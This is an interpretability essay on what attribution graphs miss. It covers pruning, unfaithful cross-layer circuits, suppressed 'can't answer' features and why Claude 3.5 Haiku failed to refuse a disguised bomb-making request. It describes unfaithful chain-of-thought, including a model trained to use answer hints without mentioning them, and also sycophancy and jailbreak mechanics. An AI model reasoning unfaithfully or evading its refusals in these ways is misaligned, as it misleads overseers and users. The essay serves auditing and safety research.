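Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it far easier to read but lowers its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the nodes comes from sources the reader cannot see. Patel and colleagues looked for a state or country in graphs of roughly 40 to 80 nodes. Those graphs came from a different model and different prompts, but the table gives some idea of how much a graph of that size can leave out.

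Pruning also depends on which output the researcher traces from. Features that represent a request as dangerous might be active in the model but have little effect on the next word it writes. A graph traced from that word would omit them, even if they could affect later words, because the algorithm is designed to remove features with little influence on the traced output.

The researcher can easily undo this loss by raising the threshold or searching the full graph by computer for a particular feature. But some tools now omit nodes before building the graph, so there is no full graph to search. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computed attributions only for the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory and the remaining features were unlikely to matter. That is reasonable when looking for the main mechanism, but a claim that something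 is absent also covers the features that were left out.

### When the replacement takes a different route

A path can also be missing because the replacement model reaches the same output in a different way. Cross-layer features are prone to this because they can write to many layers at once, which is also why they keep chains from breaking. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph has left out part of the mechanism.

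*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied this problem in a toy model that performs logical operations, where the researchers knew the true computation. The cross-layer dictionary represented circuits with several successive steps as sums of one-step circuits, which gave the right outputs but did not show the intermediate steps. In a LessWrong post on the same project, the researchers add that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. They also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer dictionaries sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

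On the Dallas prompt, an early feature for Dallas could write "Texas" into one layer and "Austin" into a later one. The graph would then show a direct edge from Dallas to Austin even if the original model derived "Austin" from "Texas". So a missing middle step is weak evidence of a shortcut until an experiment on the original model supports that reading.

Accurately copying each layer's output doesn't guarantee the same method either. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a network that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained to imitate that network can use a different mechanism. For instance, if a few inputs are very common in the training data, it could give each its own feature instead of learning the general rule.

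One figure usually quoted as a guide to how far the replacement model can be trusted is how often it predicts the same next token as the original model when it runs on its own, which is about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on prompts where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out easy cases. The test is demanding because a mistake in any layer can spoil the result. Progress seems to have been slow, since *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives a figure of about 50%. The figure measures whether the two models' outputs agree and doesn't directly measure whether the steps in between do.

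The correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effects of ablation on later features comes from 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues ignored the sign of these effects, so the figure does not establish whether the graph correctly shows which features promote others and which inhibit them. It also covers only features that were already in the graph, so a graph could score 1 and still lack half of the model's mechanisms.

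A larger dictionary does not solve all of these problems. In the experiments on the 18-layer model, larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity better, but their responses to perturbations matched the original model's slightly less well. Larger dictionaries also tend to split features more, so an auditor who uses one to close gaps may have more trouble recognising the features that fill them.

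### The made-up cosine

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have worked out a cosine with a calculator is a good test case for this. Lindsey and colleagues saw no calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. But "it didn't calculate" could mean several things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

We know without a graph that the model did not use a calculator, because it had none. It probably did not carry out a proper calculation either. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64. Because the method can reveal a real calculation in a similar setting, its failure to find one here is more informative.

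Even with the comparison, the empty graph does little to settle whether the model was purely guessing or was steering its guess towards digits that are common in cosines, a possibility that Lindsey and colleagues left open. The graph could easily miss a statistical habit like that. The dictionary may have no feature for it, the error nodes may contain it, or it may consist of many weak influences that pruning removes. That last possibility is plausible, since Ameisen and colleagues found that the same model adds two-digit numbers by combining many rough heuristics, such as "the answer is around 92" and "it ends in 5".

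In a variant of the prompt, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. The model was about to multiply its cosine by 5, and it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. This time the graph showed features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 feeding into features for 0.8. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The conclusion that the model did not calculate the cosine is much stronger here, because the researchers found what it did instead. However, the graph did not show why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method freezes attention.

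Kamath and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a similar method. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found attention heads that respond directly to whether the stated colour fits the fruit. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal going into these heads with "red" changed the answer from yes to no. They had expected the model to recall the colour first and then compare, but saw no clear evidence of that. The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first.

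Finding another mechanism doesn't prove that the expected one is absent, since models often use several at once, as in the Dallas and Austin example. But if the mechanism researchers find accounts for the answer, and changing it changes the answer as predicted, less is left for a hidden mechanism to explain. A graph that doesn't explain the answer provides no such evidence. Most graphs are probably like this, since Lindsey and colleagues judged only about a quarter of theirs satisfying. They also had a clear idea of what they would find in the cosine examples before they looked, which an auditor often won't have.

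More recent work replaces the researcher's reading of a graph with a trained detector. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, look for written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Tracing a long piece of reasoning in full takes too much memory, so they choose a few tokens in each sentence, preferring those about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would change what follows. They trace a small circuit for each sentence, turn it into a list of numbers with a second neural network, and link the sentences into a graph. They build a parallel graph from the model's activity as it processes the written text. If the two graphs differ by more than a set amount, the detector flags the reasoning as unfaithful.

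On four sets of questions, with reasoning written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the detector was right in 69% to 78% of cases and beat every other method tested on all four. It improves on the cosine example by having a measured error rate. It also doesn't need a complete graph, because it can learn the pattern of circuits behind faithful reasoning, gaps included, and compare new cases with it. But a mismatch with that pattern does not show which step was missing, or whether any was. People labelled its training examples using set criteria, such as whether the reasoning looked like a justification for an answer already chosen, so its accuracy is agreement with their judgements. It also transferred poorly between the mathematical problems, where a made-up cosine would belong, and the other sets.

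In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar avoid the need for such labels by training a model to be unfaithful. Their small Gemma model learns to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions without ever mentioning them. It gets 98% right with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning looks plausible either way. They then use cross-layer dictionaries trained on the original model as anomaly detectors. These dictionaries may well lack features for the new behaviour, so a poor fit is a reason to look more closely. In an ordinary attribution graph, a poor fit would only add to the error nodes.

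## Tracing an output that was suppressed

The paths described so far are missing because of approximations, and a better dictionary or lighter pruning would recover some of them. Paths can also be missing because of inhibition. When one feature silences another, a standard attribution graph omits both the silenced feature and the connection that silenced it, even if the replacement model copies the original perfectly.

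### How inhibition disappears from the graph

Suppose a model has a "can't answer" feature that pushes it to begin its reply with an apology. On one prompt, the feature receives +6 from the dialogue format, because the text looks like a user's question to an assistant, and −8 from a name that the model recognises. Its total input is 6 − 8 = −2, so if its threshold is zero, it does not activate.

The graph therefore has no node for this feature, so it can't include the +6 or the −8. The recognised name may still appear in the graph because it also helps the model recall the answer, but the graph doesn't show that it blocked an apology.

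If the name is less familiar and contributes −4, the input is +2 and the feature fires. A graph traced back from the apology can then show both the positive and the negative connection. The graph can therefore show inhibition only when it was too weak to stop its target from firing.

An activation of zero also doesn't show how close the feature came to firing. A feature with an input of −0.1 and one with an input of −50 both have an activation of zero, but a small change to the prompt might activate the first and probably not the second.

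### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku makes up facts about some people and admits ignorance about others. They gave the model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with an invented name and no dialogue format, and it continued with "Pickleball". That is a sensible guess for a system trained to continue text, since such a sentence usually ends with a sport. But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a person.

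The researchers traced the first token of the apology. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a parallel route to the apology outweighed them. A group of "can't answer" features was at the centre of that route. These features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it has too little information. Features that respond to almost any dialogue between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so the model seems to decline by default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features also pushes the model towards declining, and seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

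If the model declines by default, something must switch that default off when the model can answer. The Batkin graph could not show this mechanism because it was not active on that prompt. The researchers therefore asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". They then traced back from the "can't answer" features they had found on the Batkin prompt, rather than from the answer. On the Jordan prompt, these features were all either inactive or more weakly active. Features for known answers and known entities were inhibiting them, and features for Michael Jordan were activating those inhibiting features.

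They then tested the account in both directions. When they activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is weaker because it happened only some of the time and the replies suggest uncertainty but are not clear refusals, though the prompt did ask for a one-word answer.

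Activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. In the invented example, this could happen if those features added only +1 to an input of −2. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use intervention strengths that were quite high compared with the features' original activations. Rather than explain these results away, they concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

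### The wrong paper

The same circuit may explain a real error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model apologised and said it could not name one with confidence.

On the Batson prompt, none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the researchers activated them, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model made up a paper, and stronger activation increased the effect. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were already active, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt, and they were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited these known-answer and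 known-entity features, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually refused.

The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which seems to have switched off the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper. A graph traced from the wrong title would probably lead back to Karpathy's association with deep learning. That would explain why the model chose this title over others, but not why it named a title instead of refusing.

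### Do these features matter at their ordinary strength?

The high intervention strengths are a reason for caution, because a strong enough intervention on a feature may change the output through routes that the model does not normally use.

Earlier work on smaller models has the same difficulty. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 that separate films, songs, cities and basketball players the model knows about from those it does not. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another feature responded to the correct versions. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. But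 the signal they added was about twice the size of the model's entire activity at that point.

Whether such strong steering makes a model refuse depends on its direction. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate from 24% to 100%, and steering it towards "familiar" on unknown and fabricated entities lowered the rate from 73% to zero. Equally strong steering in random directions wrecked the model's output but never produced a refusal in Polish, the language of the test. The effect could still require unnaturally strong steering.

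Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published at values that occur naturally. They took pairs of matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, and copied the feature's value from the second into the first. They measured the effect as

ρ = [Y(known question, copied value) − Y(known question, own value)] / Δ

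where Y is how often the model declines to answer for lack of knowledge, and Δ is the natural difference in Y between the two kinds of question. If a model declines 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones, and copying the value raises the 10% to 15%, then ρ is 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the feature alone reproduces the whole difference.

Neither feature reproduced more than a small fraction of it. Setting the unknown-entity feature within its natural range barely changed how often the model declined, and the steering effect appeared only beyond that range. The test can detect an effect at natural values, since a refusal direction that Che and Li fitted separately produced one.

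This does not refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model in which the researchers changed groups of features together. One feature may carry only a small part of a signal that many features share. When Ferrando and colleagues altered Gemma's weights so that nothing could write along the unknown-entity feature's direction, refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model uses something in that direction. But the steering results alone cannot establish that recognising a name is what normally suppresses a refusal. The stronger evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku is the agreement between the negative connections at natural activations, the difference between the Batkin and Jordan prompts, and the direction of the intervention effects.

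A feature's label also does not reliably indicate its effect on the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but lowers the scores of refusal tokens. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a made-up country, the model had about a 99% probability of beginning its reply by copying the start of the name. An auditor who finds that a model detected an invented entity and still answered therefore cannot conclude that something suppressed a refusal, because the detector may never have promoted one.

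### Finding the feature that could have fired

Lindsey and colleagues knew which inactive features to examine because they had first seen them active on the Batkin prompt. Ameisen and colleagues expect this strategy of contrasting paired prompts to be key to many future analyses. It narrows the search from tens of millions of inactive features to those that are active on only one of the two prompts.

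Comparing prompts to trace a suppressed output requires a similar prompt on which the output does appear. Ideally, the two prompts differ in only one respect, since every other difference adds features unrelated to the suppression. The comparison also cannot reveal a feature that is inactive on both prompts, such as a safeguard that neither triggers. If nobody has ever seen the model produce the output, there is no second prompt to compare, which is a serious gap for auditors who want to rule out behaviour that has never occurred.

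A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph and trace its input instead of its activation. In the invented example, that restores the +6 and the −8. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds this into a tracing method for image-generation models. The method splits a feature's input into contributions before applying the threshold, so the calculation is exact and remains informative when the feature is inactive. It leaves out constant terms such as biases, which are the same for every source. If an inactive feature has no strong negative connections, a constant may be suppressing it, or nothing may be activating it.

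This approach requires the most specific knowledge in advance, because researchers must already know which feature to trace. It therefore loses some of the advantage of attribution graphs, which let researchers explore a mechanism without a prior hypothesis. Finding good candidates can also take a lot of work. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to arrive at their case studies.

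#### Tracing the output that lost

The researcher can instead start from the score of a token that the model did not choose, such as the "I" of an apology. By default, the public software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already makes up 95% of the probability. It would therefore omit a very unlikely refusal token unless the researcher asked for it. The library can also trace the difference between two scores, such as "Basketball" minus "I", which shows what favoured one token over the other.

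For this, the researcher needs to know how the missing output would have begun. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, collected openings by giving ten models questions with no available answer and recording the first token whenever a model admitted that it did not know. They then defined a margin,

Δ = (score of the best answering token) − (score of the best abstaining token)

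and divided it into contributions from the models' attention heads and MLPs. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. It was still generally lower for these than for answerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. When a model wrongly answered, the cumulative margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the late push towards abstaining was too small to reverse it. In one example from a small Qwen model, the final margin was +3.25.

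When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the components that favour abstaining, the rate of wrongly answered questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of wrongly declined ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. However, the response a component favours does not always predict the effect of removing it. Even removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, because it destroyed much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions.

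These models may fail to abstain because the features that promote abstaining are active but outweighed. On the Jordan prompt, other features suppress them before they can affect the score. Tracing the score for abstaining can reveal weakly active features but not fully suppressed ones, because a feature with zero activation contributes zero to every score. A researcher who finds little support for "I" would still have to determine whether nothing had activated the supporting features or other features had suppressed them.

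#### One ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This would not require the researcher to name a feature or an output in advance. For direct connections, an inactive feature t qualifies if there is some active source s for which

h(t) − A(s→t) > threshold of t

The "can't answer" feature in the example qualifies, because removing the −8 leaves +6. But suppose two recognised-name features each contribute −8. The input is then −10, and removing either one leaves −2, so a search that ablates one feature at a time would miss the "can't answer" feature. Such overlapping suppression may be common. On the Jordan prompt, known-answer and known-entity features both inhibited the "can't answer" features, and in other experiments the researchers often had to push features to negative values, not just to zero, before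 the output changed.

The search would also need a way to discard irrelevant results. With millions of features, many have large weights between them by accident, even though they are never active together and the connections never affect the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. To filter it out when they study connections across many prompts, they multiply the weight V between a source s and a target t by a measure of how often the two are active together:

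V × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

Here E is the average over many pieces of text. The adjustment removes accidental connections, but it also removes successful inhibition. If s completely suppresses t whenever s is active, then a(s) × a(t) is always zero, and so is the adjusted weight. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the harder it is to distinguish their connection from an accidental one. So even this search depends on some outside knowledge, such as which features would matter if they fired.

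### Neurons that respond to what is missing

The apology about Michael Batkin also depended partly on the absence of a recognised name, which would have switched off the "can't answer" features. The graph of the apology shows what activated those features, but not that this inhibition was missing.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study this kind of dependence in image classifiers. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation:

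f(x with the concept) < f(x without the concept)

The simplest way to build such a neuron is to give it a positive input from another source and a negative input from neurons that detect the concept. The "can't answer" features have this structure, with the dialogue format providing the positive input and recognised names providing the negative one.

Standard explanation methods tend to miss encoded absences. Attribution methods mark the parts of an image that raised or lowered the score of a class, and researchers usually apply them to images of that class. A classifier might identify Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, but photographs of setters contain no such snout for the method to mark. Hesse and colleagues therefore also use non-target attribution, which calculates attributions for the setter score on images of other classes, where the snout appears with a negative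 value. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar approach when they traced the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt.

Feature visualisation, another standard method, searches for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. If the neuron encodes the absence of something, that image leaves out the thing the researcher wants to see. Hesse and colleagues instead search for the image that gives the neuron its lowest value. They measure this value before the activation function, because that function would turn different degrees of suppression into the same zero.

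Both methods were first tested on small networks where the answer could be checked. One was a hand-built motion detector, modelled on a fruit fly circuit, that responds to rightward movement only if there is no leftward movement. Standard methods highlighted only the rightward movement, while the modified ones revealed the leftward movement that suppresses the response. Another network, trained rather than hand-built, learned to recognise images that lack a green pixel, using one positive and one negative connection.

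The researchers tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each neuron or channel in the final layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image, and measured the average activation.

| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
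| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the average activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. The contrast was larger in ResNet-50 and smaller in ViT-B/16. Disturbing the corner of the image therefore does not explain the drop. Patches from an older method, which describes neurons with logical expressions such as "not water", had barely more effect than random ones. That method finds concepts that do not overlap with a neuron's activity, but such concepts do not necessarily suppress the neuron.

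Overlooking an encoded absence can leave a model's fault uncorrected. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared beside a colourful patch and no malignant one did. When they reversed this pairing at test time, the classifier's average accuracy was 2%. An existing correction penalises the classifier for treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. With that correction, accuracy on pictures without patches reached 77%, but the classifier recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy.

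When that was penalised as well, the classifier recognised 43% of malignant lesions with a patch, up from 17%. Its accuracy on pictures without patches rose to 81%, the same as for a classifier trained on unbiased data. But it recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, which suggests that a good deal of the bias remained, although the researchers conclude that they had largely removed it.

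All of these experiments concern image classifiers, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also warn that a negative attribution does not prove that a neuron encodes an absence, because attributions can be noisy. To test this, the researcher has to add or remove the suppressor and observe the effect, as with the "can't answer" features.

### Does removing an obstacle cause the result?

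If recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal, it is not obvious that the recognition caused the model to name the wrong paper. It allowed the model to answer, but it may have had no effect on which title the model gave.

The philosopher Ned Hall discusses cases of this kind in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004). Suzy is flying a bomber to its target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. An enemy pilot sets out to shoot Suzy down, but Billy shoots the enemy down first, and Suzy bombs the target. Billy does nothing to the bomb, the target or Suzy's plane, and may be miles from all of them, but the bombing would not have happened without him. This is double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

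Hall argues that we have two concepts of causation, dependence and production, and that Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing only in the first sense. The bombing would not have happened without the shot, but no connected chain of events leads from the shot to the bombing.

On the Jordan prompt, recognising the name probably contributes to the answer through both production and double prevention. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for a similar prompt in their 18-layer model, the production runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising Jordan also suppresses the features that would have led to an apology, which is double prevention. On the Karpathy prompt, the two roles are split between the known-answer features, which do the double prevention, and the association with deep learning, which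 does the production.

An ordinary attribution graph mostly shows how a model produced its output, since each edge stands for a contribution from one active part of the model to another. Ablating a part tests whether the output depends on it. If a model named the wrong paper when asked for one by Karpathy, a developer who relied only on the graph of that answer might try to weaken the link between Karpathy and deep learning, and the model would probably just name a less plausible paper. To get the model to say it doesn't know, the developer would have to stop a familiar name from suppressing the "can't answer" features.

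We routinely treat double prevention as causation, though some philosophers deny that it is, because nothing connects the cause to the effect. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger works by removing a catch that holds back a spring, and nobody doubts that pulling the trigger causes the shot.

A more serious difficulty for tracing is that an output depends on the absence of too many things. If your plants die while you are away, any of your neighbours could have saved them, but you would blame only the one who had promised to water them. Similarly, a refusal might have come if any of thousands of inactive features had been strongly active, and a graph that included them all would explain very little. The "can't answer" features are more like the neighbour who promised, because the dialogue format normally activates them. When they are inactive, it makes sense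 to ask what suppressed them.

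## A refusal that did not come

When Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to apologise for not knowing a fact, the "can't answer" features were an obvious place to look. It is harder to investigate why a model did not refuse a harmful request, because dozens of features take part in an ordinary refusal and any of them might have failed.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku normally refuses

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It refused because mixing them produces a toxic gas, although it will write an advertisement for either one alone. So the model has to combine two harmless subjects to find a reason to refuse.

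Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems, mostly respond to ordinary text on those subjects. They feed "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of such requests, typically in a dialogue between a user and an assistant. These general features then promote the "I" that opens a refusal.

Dictionaries trained only on the kind of text used in pretraining had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that later fine-tuning connects them to a general idea of a harmful request. If so, a model can have learned a good deal about a danger without that leading to a refusal.

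The researchers built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public test set, and ranked the features by their average influence across the prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused and were strongly connected to each other. They fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that the model does more than place each request on a single scale from harmless to harmful.

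With this many features involved, one inactive feature proves little. Suppose a refusal needs a total push of 5 and forty features can each supply up to 0.5. Any ten of them at full strength are enough, so the model can refuse while the other thirty are inactive.

Some of the inactive features may also be backups. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in two open models and found features that stayed inactive until the researchers suppressed others, and then helped to sustain the refusal. An auditor who finds such a feature inactive when a model fails to refuse has not found the cause, because the feature is often inactive when the model does refuse.

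Lindsey and colleagues found the connections between these features using adjusted weights that filter out successful inhibition, so their map shows what promotes a refusal much better than it shows what prevents one.

### Three explanations for one missing refusal

In the bomb-making case, the user disguised the subject of the request. Claude 3.5 Haiku named the subject, started to comply, and then stopped and declined to give details.

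The graph for the model's refusal of the plain request shows features for bombs combining with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those fed into features for requests about dangerous weapons, which combined with features for the dialogue format to activate the harmful-request features. The harmful-request features then promoted "I".

There are at least three ways in which this chain could have failed on the disguised request:

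- The model did not recognise the request as harmful, so little or nothing drove the harmful-request features.
- The model recognised the harm and its harmful-request features were active, but the push towards complying outweighed them.
- Something drove the harmful-request features strongly enough to activate them, but other features inhibited them.

The graph shows fairly clearly why the model did not refuse at the first word of its reply. It traces how the model wrote that word, which names the subject, but the features involved never combined into a representation of what the word meant. The model seems to have written the word before representing the subject, so there was nothing yet to trigger a refusal. The claim that this representation was absent is supported by a positive account of how the model produced the word, as with the cosine that the model adjusted to fit a user's answer.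 The model also had about a 10% chance of getting the word slightly wrong, which fits that account.

But the model still did not refuse once the word appeared in plain text. The graphs for the next few words showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the graph "fails to tell us why a refusal circuit didn't activate".

All three explanations predict a graph like this. If the model did not recognise the harm, there were no harmful-request features to show. If other features suppressed them, the graph would omit them. If they were active but outweighed, they were promoting "I" rather than the word the researchers traced from, so pruning could easily have removed them. The missing path is therefore almost no evidence for any one of the three over the others.

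### What the features were doing

The researchers then looked beyond the graph and checked the activations of features related to harmful requests and refusals. Two plausible candidates were active on the word that named the subject, at about 30% and 10% of the highest values they reached on the plain request. A few others had fired earlier, but they were less specific or much weaker, two of them at around 2%.

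These figures make it unlikely that the model had a strong tendency to refuse that was narrowly outweighed. If it had, the features should have been close to their usual strength and the model should have had a fair chance of refusing, but the probability of a refusal at that point was negligible.

The figures are less helpful for separating poor recognition from inhibition. A feature at 30% of its usual activation may have received 30% of its usual input, or all of it with an inhibitor cancelling most of it. A graph traced back from these two features could distinguish the two cases, because both features were at least weakly active and the graph would therefore include their negative inputs.

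A few words later, the model had restated what it was about to explain, and features for making a bomb were now at roughly 80% of their level on the plain request. The probability of a refusal at this point was about 5%. Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies here, to refuse and to finish the explanation the model had begun. These were closely balanced, since slight variations of the prompt made the model refuse at this point with high probability.

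So "recognised but outweighed" describes the later words well but the earlier ones poorly. The reason the model did not refuse may differ from word to word, so the question needs to specify a word.

### Supplying the missing step

Comparing the graphs led the researchers to a more specific hypothesis about the earlier words. The model had represented that the subject was a bomb and that the user wanted instructions for something, but it had not connected the two, and they suspected that its attention heads had failed to do so. An ordinary graph cannot be used to test this because it holds attention fixed, but the later extension by Kamath and colleagues might be.

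Lindsey and colleagues supplied the missing step themselves. On the word that named the subject, they activated a "make a bomb" feature that had been active later in the reply, at ten times its later value. Harmful-request features then became active, and the model could refuse immediately.

For comparison, they did the same with features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths. This sometimes made the model refuse sooner than it otherwise would have, but a refusal never became the most likely outcome. The probability of a refusal rose from negligible to at most 6%.

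This comparison is the best part of the evidence because it suggests that the feature's content matters. Without it, any hard push on a bomb-related feature might seem enough to trigger a refusal.

The factor of ten is harder to accept. A few words later, when the feature was active at its natural level, the model still had only about a 5% chance of refusing, though the two situations aren't quite comparable because the model was by then in the middle of a sentence. Amplifying a feature's input enough can also hide the effect of an inhibitor. Suppose an inhibitor contributes −8 to a harmful-request feature, and the specific step would normally contribute +3. Supplying the step at ordinary strength leaves the feature at −5, so it stays inactive. At ten times that strength, the step contributes +30 and the feature fires. A researcher who saw the refusal return would blame the missing step,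 even though removing the inhibitor might have mattered more.

The model also refused only when the researchers let its attention patterns respond to the change, so the restored step produced the refusal partly by altering those patterns.

There is a more general reason not to infer a behaviour's normal cause from an intervention that successfully changes it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied directions in a Qwen model's activity that change its behaviour when researchers steer along them. They looked separately for the connections that produce the signal along a direction and those that carry the effect of steering to the output.

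After the researchers disrupted the connections that produce the refusal signal, restoring that signal alone recovered 94% of the resulting drop in a refusal score. Steering also worked well for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, lowering the average rating from 80.2 to 38.7. But when the researchers took two ordinary instructions, one inviting sycophancy and one not, and swapped only the signal along the steering direction, the swap accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour. The direction could therefore control sycophancy without being most of what normally produced it.

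The experiment supports the view that representing the specific request would have been enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse this prompt, at least if the representation was strong. In many cases, researchers can't establish even that much. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that the opposite approach, switching off the three features that each prompt had raised the most, restored none of four missing refusals.

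### A refusal without the step

In the April 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a case in which a model apparently refused a request about making a bomb without forming a representation of making one. If so, that representation is not necessary for refusing such requests.

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku another disguised version of the request, which it refused. They expected the graph to resemble the one for the plain refusal, but they found no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. Instead, features for bombs mostly fed the harmful-request features directly.

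This missing path gave the researchers a prediction to test on the original model. If the verb "make" hardly contributed to the refusal, changing it should have little effect. They changed the request to a harmless one about detecting bombs, and the model still refused. It even implied, wrongly, that the user had asked about creating explosives. This result supports the claim that the path is absent much better than the graph alone does, because the model's reply does not depend on a dictionary or a pruning threshold.

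The cause of this refusal is unclear. One feature for bombs promoted several harmful-request features, but it fired more strongly on a plain, harmless question about bombs that the model answered. When Chen and Lindsey traced back from the early harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the text looked like disguised requests that the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

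The example also shows a risk of comparing pairs of prompts. Chen and Lindsey originally meant to use this refusal as the baseline for the request that the model began to answer. The specific step was missing from both, so a search for features active on only one of the two prompts would have missed the step that the later experiment identified.

Whether a step is missing also depends on how the features are labelled. In the same update, some features looked specific to making bombs on a public set of example texts, but less so on more varied prompts. A username that merely contained the letters of "bomb" activated one of these features to 115% of its highest value in the example texts, while a phrase about how to make a bomb activated it to only 89%.

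### Missing refusals with other causes

Other models fail to refuse in ways that fit the other explanations. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring recognition of harm separately from the tendency to refuse, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers evidence that models represent the two separately. The researchers gave models harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm. Steering along a "harmfulness" direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along a "refusal" direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might have produced that answer however the model judged the request.

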